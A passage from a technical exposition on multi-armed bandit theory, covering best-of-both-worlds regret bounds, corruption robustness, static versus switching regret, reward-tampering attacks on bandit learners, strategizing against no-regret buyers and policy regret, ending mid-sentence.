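1. For arbitrary rewards, the square roots of the K probabilities add up to at most $\sqrt K$, and the sum of $1/\sqrt t$ is at most $2\sqrt T$. The regret is therefore at most $2c\sqrt{KT}$.
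2. For fixed means, the regret also equals the sum of $\Delta_i\,p_{t,i}$ over all rounds and all worse arms, because each pull of arm $i$ loses $\Delta_i$ on average.
3. Since a geometric mean is never larger than an arithmetic mean,
$$c\sqrt{\frac{p_{t,i}}{t}} \le \frac12\left(\Delta_i\,p_{t,i} + \frac{c^2}{t\,\Delta_i}\right).$$
4. Add this up over rounds and arms. The first term on the right becomes half the regret, so the regret is at most half of itself plus half the sum of $c^2/(t\Delta_i)$. Subtracting the half leaves a bound of order $c^2\sum_{i\ne i^*}\ln T/\Delta_i$.

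Pulling worse arms more often increases the regret in proportion to the probability of pulling them, but it increases the upper bound only in proportion to the square root of that probability, so large regret would contradict the inequality. The short proofs have large constants. Bubeck's version has $c=10$, and the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) has bounds of $32\sqrt{(K-1)T}$ and $256(1+\ln T)/\Delta_i$ per worse arm.

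The inequality leaves out the best arm, and the proof can leave out only one arm, so Zimmert and Seldin had to assume a unique best arm. They suspected that this assumption was unnecessary, and *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) gives an analysis without it.

Step 2 requires the gaps between the arms' mean rewards to stay fixed, but the means themselves can change. The logarithmic guarantee therefore still holds when all the arms get better or worse by the same amount, even in response to the learner's own choices. UCB1 and Thompson sampling can do badly in this setting, because a learner that pulls a bad arm mostly when rewards are high will overrate it. Zimmert and Seldin constructed such an environment in which both had almost linear regret, while Tsallis-INF's regret was logarithmic.

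### What an adaptive adversary rules out

Tsallis-INF's bounds are on pseudo-regret, and they could not be on anything much stronger. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, considered any learner whose pseudo-regret on stationary two-armed problems with a gap of 1/8 is at most of order $(\ln T)^\beta$ for some β below 2. For any α below 1 and any ε above 0, and for long enough runs, they proved two limits:

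- Some oblivious adversary causes a regret of order $T^\alpha$ with a probability of order $T^{-\varepsilon}$.
- Some adaptive adversary causes an *expected* regret of order $T^{\alpha-\varepsilon}$.

The proof starts with a stationary problem in which arm 1 always pays ½ and arm 2 is worse by 1/8 on average.

1. Divide the run into phases of length $T^\alpha$, $3T^\alpha$, $9T^\alpha$ and so on. The number of phases is of order $\ln T$, so in some phase the learner pulls arm 2 only about $(\ln T)^{\beta-1}$ times.
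2. From the start of that phase, make arm 2 better than arm 1 by 1/8.
3. With so few pulls, the learner may by chance see nothing unusual in the whole phase. The probability of this is about $\exp(-(\ln T)^{\beta-1})$, up to a constant in the exponent. Because β is below 2, it shrinks more slowly than any negative power of $T$.
4. In that case the learner loses 1/8 per round to arm 2 for the whole phase. The earlier phases, when arm 1 was better, add up to less than half that length, so they cannot make up for the loss.

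In the other runs the learner detects the improvement, switches to arm 2 and earns more than either fixed arm would. Its regret in those runs is negative, which can keep the average regret small. An adaptive adversary prevents this by making arm 2 worse again once the learner has pulled it more than about $(\ln T)^{\beta-1}$ times in the phase. Negative regret then no longer offsets the losses in the unlucky runs.

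The limits apply to some measures of regret and not to others:

| Regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, against adversarial rewards | Compatible with pseudo-regret of order $\ln T$ on stationary problems? |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-regret, any adversary | Yes |
| Expected regret, oblivious adversary | Yes |
| Expected regret, adaptive adversary | No |
| Regret in all but a fraction $T^{-\varepsilon}$ of runs, either adversary | No |

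Accepting regret of order $(\ln T)^2$ on stationary problems removes the conflict, and SAO achieves the stronger guarantees with that regret. Auer and Chiang also showed that an algorithm built like SAO can match the first row up to a logarithmic factor. Its individual tests are often wrong, and it switches to Exp3.P only after about $\ln T$ of them have indicated a change. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), which studies problems where the learner pulls several arms at once, warns that the separation carries over to another setting only if the comparison, the adversary and the rates all match.

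### Stationary rewards with some corruption

Many environments lie between the two models. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly triggers a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, which makes the advertisement look unpopular. Most of the data still come from ordinary users. In their model, rewards are drawn from fixed distributions, but an adversary may alter them before the learner pulls an arm. The corruption budget C is an upper bound on the total, over all rounds, of the largest change to any arm's reward in each round.

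An adversary can defeat UCB1 by changing only a few rewards, because it can predict UCB1's choices. Suppose two arms give rewards of 1 or 0, with means of 0.9 and 0.5, and the adversary sets arm 1's reward to 0 whenever UCB1 is about to pull it. Arm 1's average stays at zero, so UCB1 pulls it only when its exploration bonus has grown large enough, about 70 times in 20,000 rounds. The adversary changes about 63 rewards from 1 to 0, and UCB1 loses about 8,000 in total reward. Algorithms that drop an arm permanently are just as fragile. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) notes that a little corruption can make them discard the best arm.

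To limit the effect of corruption, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of an elimination algorithm side by side, some of which the learner uses only rarely. A copy used in 1% of rounds receives on average only 1% of the corruption, so it learns slowly but reliably, and it can eliminate arms from the faster copies. The learner doesn't need to know C, and the regret is logarithmic when C = 0 and grows in proportion to C, up to logarithmic factors.

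Tsallis-INF needs no modification. Corruption can change the learner's total reward by at most C and the best arm's by at most C, so step 2 of the self-bounding argument holds with an error of at most 2C. Zimmert and Seldin get a pseudo-regret of order

$$\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i} + \sqrt{C\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i}}.$$

In the example with a budget of 63, their theorem limits the pseudo-regret to about 310, compared with UCB1's 8,000.

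Lykouris and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the regret of single runs, adapting a proof by Auer and Chiang. If an algorithm has logarithmic pseudo-regret without corruption, then for any ε there is a problem with corruption of order $T^\varepsilon$ on which its regret is also of order $T^\varepsilon$, with a probability that does not shrink as T grows. This does not contradict the square-root dependence on C, which applies to pseudo-regret, where runs in which the learner beats every fixed arm can offset the bad ones.

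### Why static and switching regret need different exploration rates

All the guarantees so far are for static regret. In the running example, Tsallis-INF guarantees a total of at least about 9,200, although the sequence with one switch earns 14,000. A learner could use Exp3.S instead, but it would have to decide how many changes to expect. Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, point out that the choice between the two standards is partly a matter of description, because a stationary environment with a few corrupted stretches is the same as an environment whose rewards change and change back. They therefore ask for one algorithm that does well on both static and dynamic regret.

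The difficulty is deciding how often to check an arm that looks bad. Suppose arm 1 always gives ½, and arm 2 gives 0 except during occasional rises, when it gives 1. With T = 20,000 and S = 100, arm 2 can rise 50 times. Suppose each rise lasts 200 rounds. The learner pulls arm 1 but checks arm 2 with probability ε in each round. When a check finds a rise, the learner stays on arm 2 until the rise ends.

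| Checking rate ε | Loss on checks if arm 2 never rises | Loss from finding 50 rises late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.007 | 70 | 2,700 |

The lower rate, about $1/\sqrt T$, suits static regret, which should be of order $\sqrt T$, or 141. The higher rate, of order $\sqrt{S/T}$, suits switching regret. No single rate gives both the best static regret and the best switching regret.

### The impossibility for adaptive adversaries

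Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that a learner facing an adaptive adversary must trade static regret against switching regret. If the learner guarantees static regret of order $c\sqrt{KT}$, then for every S of order at least $c^2$ the adversary can force switching regret of order $(S/c)\sqrt{KT}$, or of order T if that is smaller. This holds even if the learner is told of each change as it happens. They also gave an algorithm that achieves this trade-off up to logarithmic factors.

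Their construction has random rewards and more than two arms. Qian and Wei gave a sharper version with two arms and no noise, in which the learner knows S. It uses the arms from the example above, and the adversary decides when arm 2's reward rises.

1. Divide the run into S/2 equal epochs, here 50 epochs of 400 rounds. Choose a length M for the rises and set $N = T/(SM)$. With M = 50, N is 4.
2. Before each epoch, the adversary works out how often the learner would pull arm 2 on average if arm 2 stayed at 0. If the answer is N or more, the adversary leaves arm 2 alone. The learner then loses at least N/2, here 2, relative to arm 1.
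3. If the answer is less than N, the adversary looks for a good place to hide a rise. The epoch contains 2N stretches of M rounds, here eight, so in at least one of them the learner makes no more than half a pull of arm 2 on average. The adversary raises arm 2 during that stretch.
4. With a probability of at least ½, the learner never pulls arm 2 during the rise and loses M/2, here 25, relative to the best sequence.
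5. If the learner does pull arm 2 during the rise, the adversary immediately sets arm 2 back to 0. The learner has gained only ½ on arm 1.

If more than three quarters of the epochs have no rise, the static regret is at least of order $SN$. Otherwise, at least a quarter of the epochs have a rise, and the dynamic regret is at least of order $SM$. A static regret guarantee of $R$ rules out the first case only when $N$ exceeds about $R/S$. The adversary therefore chooses $N$ just above $R/S$, which makes the dynamic regret at least of order $SM = T/N \approx ST/R$. The product of the two regrets is then at least of order $ST$.

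A learner with static regret of order $\sqrt T$ must have dynamic regret of order $S\sqrt T$. Without that limit on static regret, a learner can achieve dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{ST}$. For S = 100 and T = 20,000, with constants set to 1, these dynamic regrets are about 14,000 and 1,400.

Marinov and Zimmert conclude that any method that adapts to an unknown number of switches against an oblivious adversary must fail against an adaptive one. In bandit-over-bandit, for instance, both levels can run algorithms that are safe against adaptive adversaries, but the combination is not safe. Exp3's guarantee at the upper level requires the adversary to set each reward before Exp3 chooses. But the reward for choosing a copy is the total it earns over a whole block, and an adaptive adversary can react to what the copy does during the block.

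### Gains that pay for the exploration

An oblivious adversary can't cancel a rise after the learner finds it. In the example with 50 rises of 200 rounds, the learner with a checking rate of 0.05 finds each rise after about 20 rounds and earns ½ more per round than arm 1 for the remaining 180. This puts it about 4,500 ahead of arm 1 over the run, while its checks outside the rises lose only about 250. Frequent checks increase static regret only when there is nothing to find, and in that case rare checks don't harm dynamic regret.

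Qian and Wei turned this into an algorithm, which they first explain on a simplified problem. The run has about $\sqrt T$ epochs of $\sqrt T$ rounds (here 141 epochs of 141 rounds), and arm 2 rises once per epoch, for at most half of it. Before each epoch, the learner chooses to stay on arm 1 throughout or to check arm 2 with probability $T^{-1/4}$ (here 0.084) and follow any rise it finds. The table gives the regret per epoch, using upper bounds for the checking strategy.

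| Length of the rise | Stay: static | Stay: dynamic | Check: static | Check: dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 0 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 24 rounds | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 60 rounds | 0 | 30 | −18 | 12 |

A learner that knew the length of each rise in advance would stay when a rise was short and check when it was long. Its static regret would never be positive, and its dynamic regret would be at most 12 per epoch, or about 1,700 ($T^{3/4}$) in total.

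The real learner doesn't know the lengths, so it chooses between the strategies at random. It uses Blackwell approachability, a method for keeping several running totals under control at once. The learner keeps one weight for static regret and one for dynamic regret, and shifts weight towards whichever is doing worse. It sets the probability of checking so that the unknown length of the rise cancels out of the weighted sum of its two estimated regrets. It checks more often when dynamic regret has more weight, and it uses the epochs in which it checks to estimate how long the rises are.

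The general algorithm works for K arms and any oblivious sequence of noise-free rewards. With high probability, its static regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ and its dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{SKT}$, up to logarithms. It must know the number of changes to set its checking rate. The rewards must also be noise-free, because the algorithm relies on a single pull to reveal a change. With noisy rewards, the learner would need many more pulls to confirm each change, which would push its static regret above the optimal order.

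### Every number of switches at once

In 2019, Auer, Gajane and Ortner asked for a single algorithm that achieves the best switching regret for every S, on arbitrary rewards, without knowing S. Marinov and Zimmert showed that this is impossible against adaptive adversaries. For oblivious adversaries, Mengxiao Zhang's algorithm of September 2026 has expected regret of the optimal order for every S, up to a factor of $(\ln T)^4$.

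Zhang's algorithm uses a main learner of the Exp3.S type with learning rate η. As with Exp3.S itself, the best η increases with the number of switches, but the regret bound includes a term that grows with η and is about $\eta KT$. The algorithm therefore starts with a low rate and raises it only when there is evidence that the main learner is too slow. The comparison sequence plays a single arm on each of at most S + 1 stretches, so if the main learner is far behind the sequence, one fixed arm must be clearly beating it on some stretch. The algorithm looks for such stretches as evidence, without trying to find the switches themselves.

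1. It divides the run into intervals of length 1, again into intervals of length 2, and so on for every power of two. Any stretch of rounds breaks up into a few of these intervals, with the number growing only as $\ln T$.
2. On each interval it runs a test, which is a small exponential-weights learner with K + 1 options. It can follow the main learner or favour one of the K arms instead. At T = 20,000, up to 15 tests run at the same time.
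3. A fair coin toss decides the use of each round. In a main round, the algorithm draws an arm from the main learner's probabilities and updates only the main learner. In a test round, it leaves the main learner unchanged, shifts the probabilities slightly towards the arms that the tests favour, draws an arm and updates only the tests.
4. After each test round, it adds to a running credit an unbiased estimate of how much better the shifted probabilities were than the main learner's.
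5. When the credit reaches $4KT\eta$, it doubles η, resets the credit to zero and restarts the main learner and the tests.

The algorithm's earlier gain over its main learner offsets the effect of the higher learning rate. After doubling, the term that grows with the learning rate is at most $2\eta KT$ for the rest of the run, and the gain is already about twice that. Similarly, in Qian and Wei's algorithm, gains from briefly good arms offset the losses from the exploration that found them. Here, though, the learner doesn't need to know S, and the rewards can be any oblivious sequence, including noisy ones.

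The tests create two problems. First, there are about 2T of them over the run, so even a small starting loss for each would add up to too much. Each test therefore begins with a weight of $T/(T+1)$ on following the main learner, so a test that finds nothing loses almost nothing. Second, the size of the advantage a test will find is unknown beforehand. A large advantage is easy to detect at almost any learning rate, while a small one requires a high rate, which also makes the test more sensitive to noise. Zhang gives each test a random learning rate, usually low and occasionally high. Tests often miss small advantages as a result, but those contribute little to the regret, and the proof uses only the total over many intervals.

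The result concerns orders of growth and has no practical use at ordinary run lengths. With K = 2 and T = 20,000, the starting learning rate is 0.4, about twenty times that of Exp3.S tuned for one switch. The first doubling requires a credit of 64,000, but the credit grows by at most 1 per round, so the algorithm would never double its rate. With two arms, no switches and the unspecified constant set to 1, the regret bound falls below T only after about 600 billion rounds.

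## Rewards that respond to the learner: the case for adversarial algorithms

Zhang's algorithm works only if the rewards don't depend on what the learner does, and most of the theory of drifting means makes the same assumption. In practice, they often do depend on it. A goalkeeper who keeps diving left changes where the next kicker aims. A search engine can set the minimum price in an advertising auction based on an advertiser's earlier bids, and Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) mention anecdotal evidence in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* that such prices change over time. People become less likely to click on an advertisement the more often they see it.

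When rewards respond to the learner, the usual advice is to choose an Exp3-type algorithm, since adversarial theory assumes nothing about where rewards come from. This advice is sound when rewards can react quickly and against the learner, but it has much less support when they react slowly. In some settings, Exp3 itself is easy to exploit.

### Why Exp3's guarantee survives

Exp3's proof averages over the learner's draws only in its last step. The rewards in that step are fixed numbers if the adversary is oblivious, but if it is adaptive, $x_{t,i}$ depends on the learner's earlier draws and so is random too. The step still works if we average over one round's draw at a time, holding the earlier draws fixed.

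1. Hold the draws of rounds 1 to $t-1$ fixed. They determine the probabilities $p_{t,i}$. If the adversary sets its rewards before the learner draws, they also determine $x_{t,i}$. (If the adversary randomises, hold its random choices fixed as well.)
2. Only the draw $I_t$ is still random, so the estimate averages $x_{t,i}$, as before.
3. Now average over the earlier draws and add up the rounds. Arm $i$'s estimated total $\hat G_i$ has the same average as its true total $G_i$.

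The earlier steps of the proof hold on every run for any rewards between 0 and 1, so the bound is still $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, but it now limits only pseudo-regret. Exp3.P's proof conditions on the past in the same way.

If an opponent can see the learner's choice before setting the reward, and always gives 0 to the chosen arm and 1 to the others, then no algorithm, including Exp3, can earn anything.

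By the same argument, Exp3.S keeps its guarantee for a fixed number of switches. Marinov and Zimmert's impossibility result implies that methods that adapt to an unknown number of switches lose their guarantees.

### Slow reactions within a variation budget

UCB algorithms that forget old rewards may also cope with rewards that react to the learner, as long as they react slowly. The models of Besbes and colleagues and of Wei and Srivastava exclude such reactions. *Hedging the Drift* (2019), which analyses sliding-window UCB for linear bandits, lets an adversary choose the drift, but only an oblivious one. None of these restrictions is necessary for regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

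Suppose that each mean $\mu_{t,i}$ may depend on everything that happened before round $t$, but the total movement of the means never exceeds V on any run. Advertisements that wear out can satisfy this condition. If each one's click rate starts at 0.9, falls as people see it, never recovers and never drops below 0.1, then the click rates of K advertisements move by at most 0.8K in total, whichever ones the learner shows.

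One version of sliding-window UCB uses a window of τ rounds and gives each arm a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm within the window.

1. An arm's average over the window is the average of its means at those pulls, plus noise.
2. Let $D_t$ be the movement of the means over the window that ends at round $t$. Each of those means is within $D_t$ of the current one.
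3. Given the past, each reward's deviation from its mean averages zero. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's to such sequences, so the noise is almost certainly smaller than the bonus for every arm in every round.
4. Each arm's index is then at least its mean minus $D_t$, and at most its mean plus $D_t$ and twice its bonus. Since the learner pulls the arm with the highest index, it loses at most $2D_t$ plus twice that arm's bonus.
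5. The movement in any one round falls inside at most τ windows, so the $D_t$ add up to at most $\tau V$. Adding up the bonuses as well gives a dynamic regret of at most about
$$2\tau V + 4T\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln T}{\tau}} + \frac{KT}{\tau},$$
where the last term allows for pulls of arms that have no rewards in the window.

With the best window, the regret is of order $(KV\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. Restarting UCB every τ rounds gives the same order by the same argument.

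Wei and Srivastava's sharper proof for restarted MOSS does not carry over as written when the mean rewards react to the learner's choices. The noise can then influence which arm counts as the best in a batch, so the proof would have to cover all K arms at once.

A similar problem affects Rexp3. Its proof compares each batch with the best single arm of that batch, which may now differ from run to run, while Exp3's guarantee covers only pseudo-regret. Exp3.P solves this. Restart it every $B$ rounds, and treat each batch as a fresh run against an adaptive adversary. By the bound that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove, the expected realised regret in a batch is at most $5.15\sqrt{BK\ln K}+\sqrt{BK/\ln K}$. The best arm's total reward can differ from the total of its means, which adds at most $\sqrt{B\ln K/2}$ on average. The drift loss is at most $2VB$ over the whole run, as for Rexp3. The dynamic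 regret is therefore at most about

$$2VB + \frac{T}{\sqrt B}\left(5.15\sqrt{K\ln K}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{\ln K}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2}}\right),$$

which is of order $(KV\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ for the best $B$.

The lower bound for drifting means still applies, because means that ignore the learner are a special case. Both families therefore achieve the best possible order of regret, up to logarithmic factors. With K = 2, T = 20,000 and V = 0.8, the upper bounds are about 6,700 for restarted Exp3.P and 14,000 for sliding-window UCB, both too loose to show which algorithm is better. For slow reactions, the theory gives little reason to prefer Exp3, and the published tests favoured UCB variants, though they did not include reactions.

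All of this depends on V being small. If advertisements recover while people don't see them, click rates can fall and rise throughout the run, and V can grow in proportion to T. Both bounds then allow the learner to lose a constant amount per round.

### Fast reactions in a game

An opponent in a game can change every arm's reward completely from one round to the next. In matching pennies, for example, the learner's arms are heads and tails. The learner and an opponent each show a coin, and the learner receives 1 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) points out that a penalty kick is the same game, with the goalkeeper trying to match the kicker's side.

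Dynamic regret bounds say nothing useful here, but a bound on static regret does. Let $A_{ij}$ be the learner's reward when it pulls arm $i$ and the opponent plays move $j$. The value of the game is

$$v = \max_{p}\,\min_j \sum_i p_i A_{ij},$$

the most that a learner who knew $A$ could guarantee per round by drawing arms with fixed probabilities $p$. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, whatever mixture of moves an opponent uses, some single arm earns at least $v$ per round against that mixture. Now take the moves that the opponent actually made over T rounds. They form such a mixture, so the best single arm would have earned at least $vT$ against them. Hence

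$$\text{learner's total reward} \;\ge\; vT - R_{\text{static}}.$$

For expected rewards, a bound on pseudo-regret is enough, since we can apply the same argument to the opponent's average frequencies. The learner doesn't need to know the payoffs, see the opponent's moves or assume anything about the opponent's aims. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) criticises static regret as a measure against adaptive adversaries, but the flaw in static regret's benchmark does not weaken this guarantee.

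In matching pennies, $v$ is ½. The loss version of Exp3 has a pseudo-regret of at most about 235 over 20,000 rounds, so it earns at least about 9,765 on average against any opponent. UCB1 has no such guarantee. If heads is arm 1, an opponent who alternates tails and heads, starting with tails, recreates the reward table on which UCB1 earned nothing, without having to simulate the algorithm.

| Opponent | Total reward of UCB1 | Average total reward of Exp3 |
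|---|---|---|
| Alternates tails and heads | 0 | at least 9,765 |
| Shows heads at random 60% of the time | about 11,930 | at least 11,765 |
| Always shows heads | about 19,980 | at least 19,765 |

UCB1 does well against the opponents who don't react to it and very badly against the one who does. A learner who tosses a fair coin earns 10,000 against all three, but must know that the value is ½ and gains nothing from an opponent's bad habits.

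Can an opponent really take the last few hundred from a learner like Exp3? Suppose the learner uses exponential weights with full information and a learning rate η, and the opponent alternates heads and tails. After a round of heads, the learner shows heads with a probability of about $\frac12+\frac{\eta}{4}$. The opponent then shows tails, so the learner wins with a probability of about $\frac12-\frac{\eta}{4}$, and the scores are level again. The learner therefore loses about $\eta/4$ in each pair of rounds. With η = 0.017, a standard setting for 20,000 rounds, the total loss is about 42.

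*No Coin Left Behind* (2026) tests this kind of alternating play in a random zero-sum game with 30 moves for each player. The opponent gained something by playing its best fixed mixture, because the learner wasted rounds on bad responses, and gained more by alternating. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also found that, under their conditions, noise in the record of past payoffs does not protect the learner. With a learning rate that shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, an opponent who knows the update rule can still gain an amount of order $\sqrt T$ above the value of the game. The learner's regret bound prevents the gain from growing in proportion to T.

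If the learner also sees the opponent's moves, a UCB algorithm becomes a serious candidate again. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, keep an optimistic estimate for every pair of moves, solve the game that these estimates describe and draw an arm from the resulting probabilities. With $m$ moves for the opponent, their algorithm's shortfall from the value is at most

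$$1+2\sqrt{mKT\ln(2mKT^2)}$$

against any opponent. In matching pennies this is about 2,650, a much weaker guarantee than Exp3's, but on random games their algorithm did better than Exp3. Randomising is not enough by itself. They also built a game in which Thompson sampling loses a quarter of a unit per round for ever, because the opponent never makes the one move that would reveal a payoff the learner is unsure about.

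The shortfall of order $\sqrt T$ may be avoidable in such games. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) reports tests on a game with two moves per player, in runs of up to 100 million rounds. A new algorithm's shortfall appeared to grow more slowly than any power of T, while the shortfalls of Exp3 and O'Donoghue and colleagues' UCB grew at a rate approaching $\sqrt T$.

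### Attacks on the reward signal

Someone who can tamper with the reward on its way to the learner has more power than an opponent in a game, who commits to a move before seeing the learner's draw. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees the arm and its reward in each round and can then alter the reward. The attacker tries to make the learner pull a particular inferior arm, the target, in nearly every round, while keeping the total change to the rewards as small as possible.

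The attacker lowers the rewards of every arm except the target. The learner soon rarely pulls those arms, so the attacker seldom has to change a reward. Raising the target's rewards instead would require a change in nearly every round. The attacker doesn't know the mean rewards beforehand and estimates them from the rewards it observes.

Adversarial algorithms are also vulnerable to attack. Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, noticed that if an attacker replaces rewards according to a fixed rule, the learner behaves exactly as it would with a different reward table. Its regret guarantee then applies to that other table, in which the arm the attacker wants pulled is the best one. The attacker needs to know only how fast the learner's regret grows, not which algorithm it uses.

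| Learner | Condition | Order of the total change |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy with ε shrinking as $1/t$ | | $\ln T$ |
| UCB | attacker does not know T | $\ln T$ |
| UCB | attacker knows T | $\sqrt{\ln T}$ |
| Any algorithm with regret of order $T^\alpha$ | target always pays at least ρ | $T^{\alpha}/\rho$ |
| Any algorithm with regret of order $T^\alpha$ | any rewards | $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$ |

For Exp3, α is ½ and the last two rows are of order $\sqrt T$ and $T^{3/4}$. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) contains another attack on UCB of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$ and the first lower bound on the total change. Ma and Zhou prove that no attack that works without knowledge of the algorithm has a smaller order than theirs.

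Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.9, arm 2 always gives 0.5, and the attacker sets arm 1's reward to 0 whenever the learner pulls it. With these altered rewards, each pull of arm 1 loses 0.5 relative to arm 2. Exp3's regret is then at most about 235, so on average it pulls arm 1 at most 471 times in 20,000 rounds. The attacker removes at most about 424 in reward, while the learner loses at least 7,800 by pulling arm 2 instead of arm 1. In the earlier corruption example, changing about 63 rewards was enough to do similar damage to UCB1. Exp3 therefore forces the attacker to change more rewards but does not prevent the attack. A smaller regret bound reduces the number of changes needed, because the learner abandons arm 1 sooner.

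These attacks are consistent with the robustness of Tsallis-INF to corrupted rewards. The corruption budget C also counts changes to arms that the learner doesn't pull, so lowering arm 1 by 0.9 in all 20,000 rounds would use a budget of 18,000. An attacker who acts after the draw can show the learner the same rewards by altering only those of the arm just pulled.

### Opponents with aims of their own

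In a zero-sum game, a limit on the learner's losses also limits the opponent's gains. A sale is not zero-sum, because it can benefit both the buyer and the seller. A buyer with small regret earns about as much as its best fixed bid would have, but the seller may earn far more than it could from a buyer who understood the seller's plan.

In an example from Braverman and colleagues, a seller offers one item per round for 20,000 rounds. The item's value to the buyer is drawn anew each round and is ¼ with probability ½, ½ with probability ¼, and 1 with probability ¼. The buyer runs a separate copy of Exp3 for each value and chooses between bidding 0, which gets nothing, and bidding 1, which gets the item. The seller charges nothing for a bid of 1 in the first 10,000 rounds and charges 1 after that.

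Each copy keeps bidding 1 as long as that bid has the higher total. With a value of ¼, the buyer gains ¼ per free item and then loses ¾ per purchase, so its total falls to zero around round 13,333. With a value of ½, gains and losses are both ½, so the total reaches zero only at the end.

| Value to the buyer | Rounds with this value | Buyer stops bidding 1 | Total paid | Buyer's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
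| ¼ | 10,000 | after round 13,333 | 1,667 | 0 |
| ½ | 5,000 | at the end of the run | 2,500 | 0 |
| 1 | 5,000 | at the end of the run | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The seller earns about 6,667, while the best fixed price would earn 5,000. All three copies have a static regret of about zero, since neither bid would have earned more over the whole run. The buyer would have gained 5,000 by taking the free items and then leaving. The seller profits from Exp3's slow response to change, which also made it miss the drop in the running example.

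Exp3 is vulnerable because it is mean-based, Braverman and colleagues' term for an algorithm that rarely pulls an arm whose total reward so far is well behind the best. By offering more bids and timing the free and expensive periods carefully, the seller can collect nearly all of the item's value to the buyer, about 10,000 here. The same scheme works for any distribution of the buyer's values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to several buyers.

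*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares what an opponent can gain in general games with the Stackelberg value, the most the opponent could earn per round by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the learner respond as well as possible. Under mild conditions, the opponent can get arbitrarily close to that value against any learner with no static regret in the long run. Against a mean-based learner with three arms, the opponent can sometimes get much more. In one of the paper's games, with payoffs between −2 and 2, the Stackelberg value is 0, but an opponent who makes one move for the first half of the run and another for the rest earns about 1 per round.

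They also found that a learner can defend itself by keeping its swap regret small. Swap regret groups the rounds by which arm the learner pulled, and adds up how much more the learner could have earned by replacing each arm with the best single alternative in that arm's rounds. In the example above, the learner spends most of the second half on an arm that gives it a reward of 0, though another would have given 1. Static regret doesn't count this loss because the other arm did badly in the first half. Against a learner whose swap regret per round goes to zero, the opponent cannot earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. Such learners are easy to build with a method by Blum and Mansour, described in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026), that turns any algorithm with small static regret into one with small swap regret.

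Deng and colleagues also prove that a learner with only two arms is safe, because small static regret then implies small swap regret. The buyer lost out with only two bids, but the theorem doesn't apply there because the item's value to the buyer keeps changing and the buyer learns separately for each value. Braverman and colleagues therefore have the buyer compare what it earned at each value with what it would have earned by copying its bids at lower values. At a value of ½, copying the bids it made at a value of ¼ would have earned about 833 instead of 0. If the buyer also keeps this kind of regret small, the seller's best plan in the long run is to charge the best fixed price every time.

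A simpler precaution is never to bid more than the item is worth, but this helps only partly. The seller can start with a minimum price of ½ and lower it to ¼ after a third of the run. By then, the buyer who values the item at 1 has done so well with the higher bid that it never switches to the lower one, and the seller earns about 5,833.

Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the most profitable plan against a given learner, and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that the problem is computationally hard for mean-based learners. This hardness does little to protect buyers, since a seller can give something away for a while and then charge for it without any computation.

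## Policy regret: comparing with what would have happened

Static regret and swap regret both use the rewards of the rounds as played, even if different pulls would have changed those rewards.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, pointed out that a learner can get a small static regret either by earning a lot or by pulling arms that make every alternative give low rewards. Suppose that all arms give 0 in any round that follows a pull of arm 1. A learner that always pulls arm 1 earns at most 1 in the whole run, but its static regret is also at most 1, because every arm gives 0 from round 2 on.

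The two aims can even conflict. The 2018 paper on repeated games by Arora and colleagues gives a two-armed example. If the previous two pulls were both of arm 1, arm 1 gives ½ and arm 2 gives 1. Otherwise, both arms give 0. Over 20,000 rounds, three ways of playing compare as follows.

| Pulls | Total reward | Static regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 throughout | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
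| Arm 1 twice, then arm 2, repeated | 6,667 | 0 | 3,333 |
| Arm 2 throughout | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

The learner that stays on arm 1 earns the most but has the worst static regret, since arm 2 would have given 1 in nearly every round. But if the learner had switched to arm 2, it would have earned 1 once and then nothing for the next two rounds. To avoid static regret, a learner has to leave arm 1 whenever the higher reward is available, which limits it to at most a third per round. So in this game every strategy has either static regret or policy regret proportional to $T$.

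### The two formulas

Write $x_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ for the reward in round $t$ if the learner's pulls so far have been $a_1,\dots,a_t$. Any adaptive adversary fits this notation, because it can settle in advance how it will react to every possible sequence of pulls. For the pulls $I_1,\dots,I_T$ that the learner actually makes, static regret (in its pseudo-regret form) is

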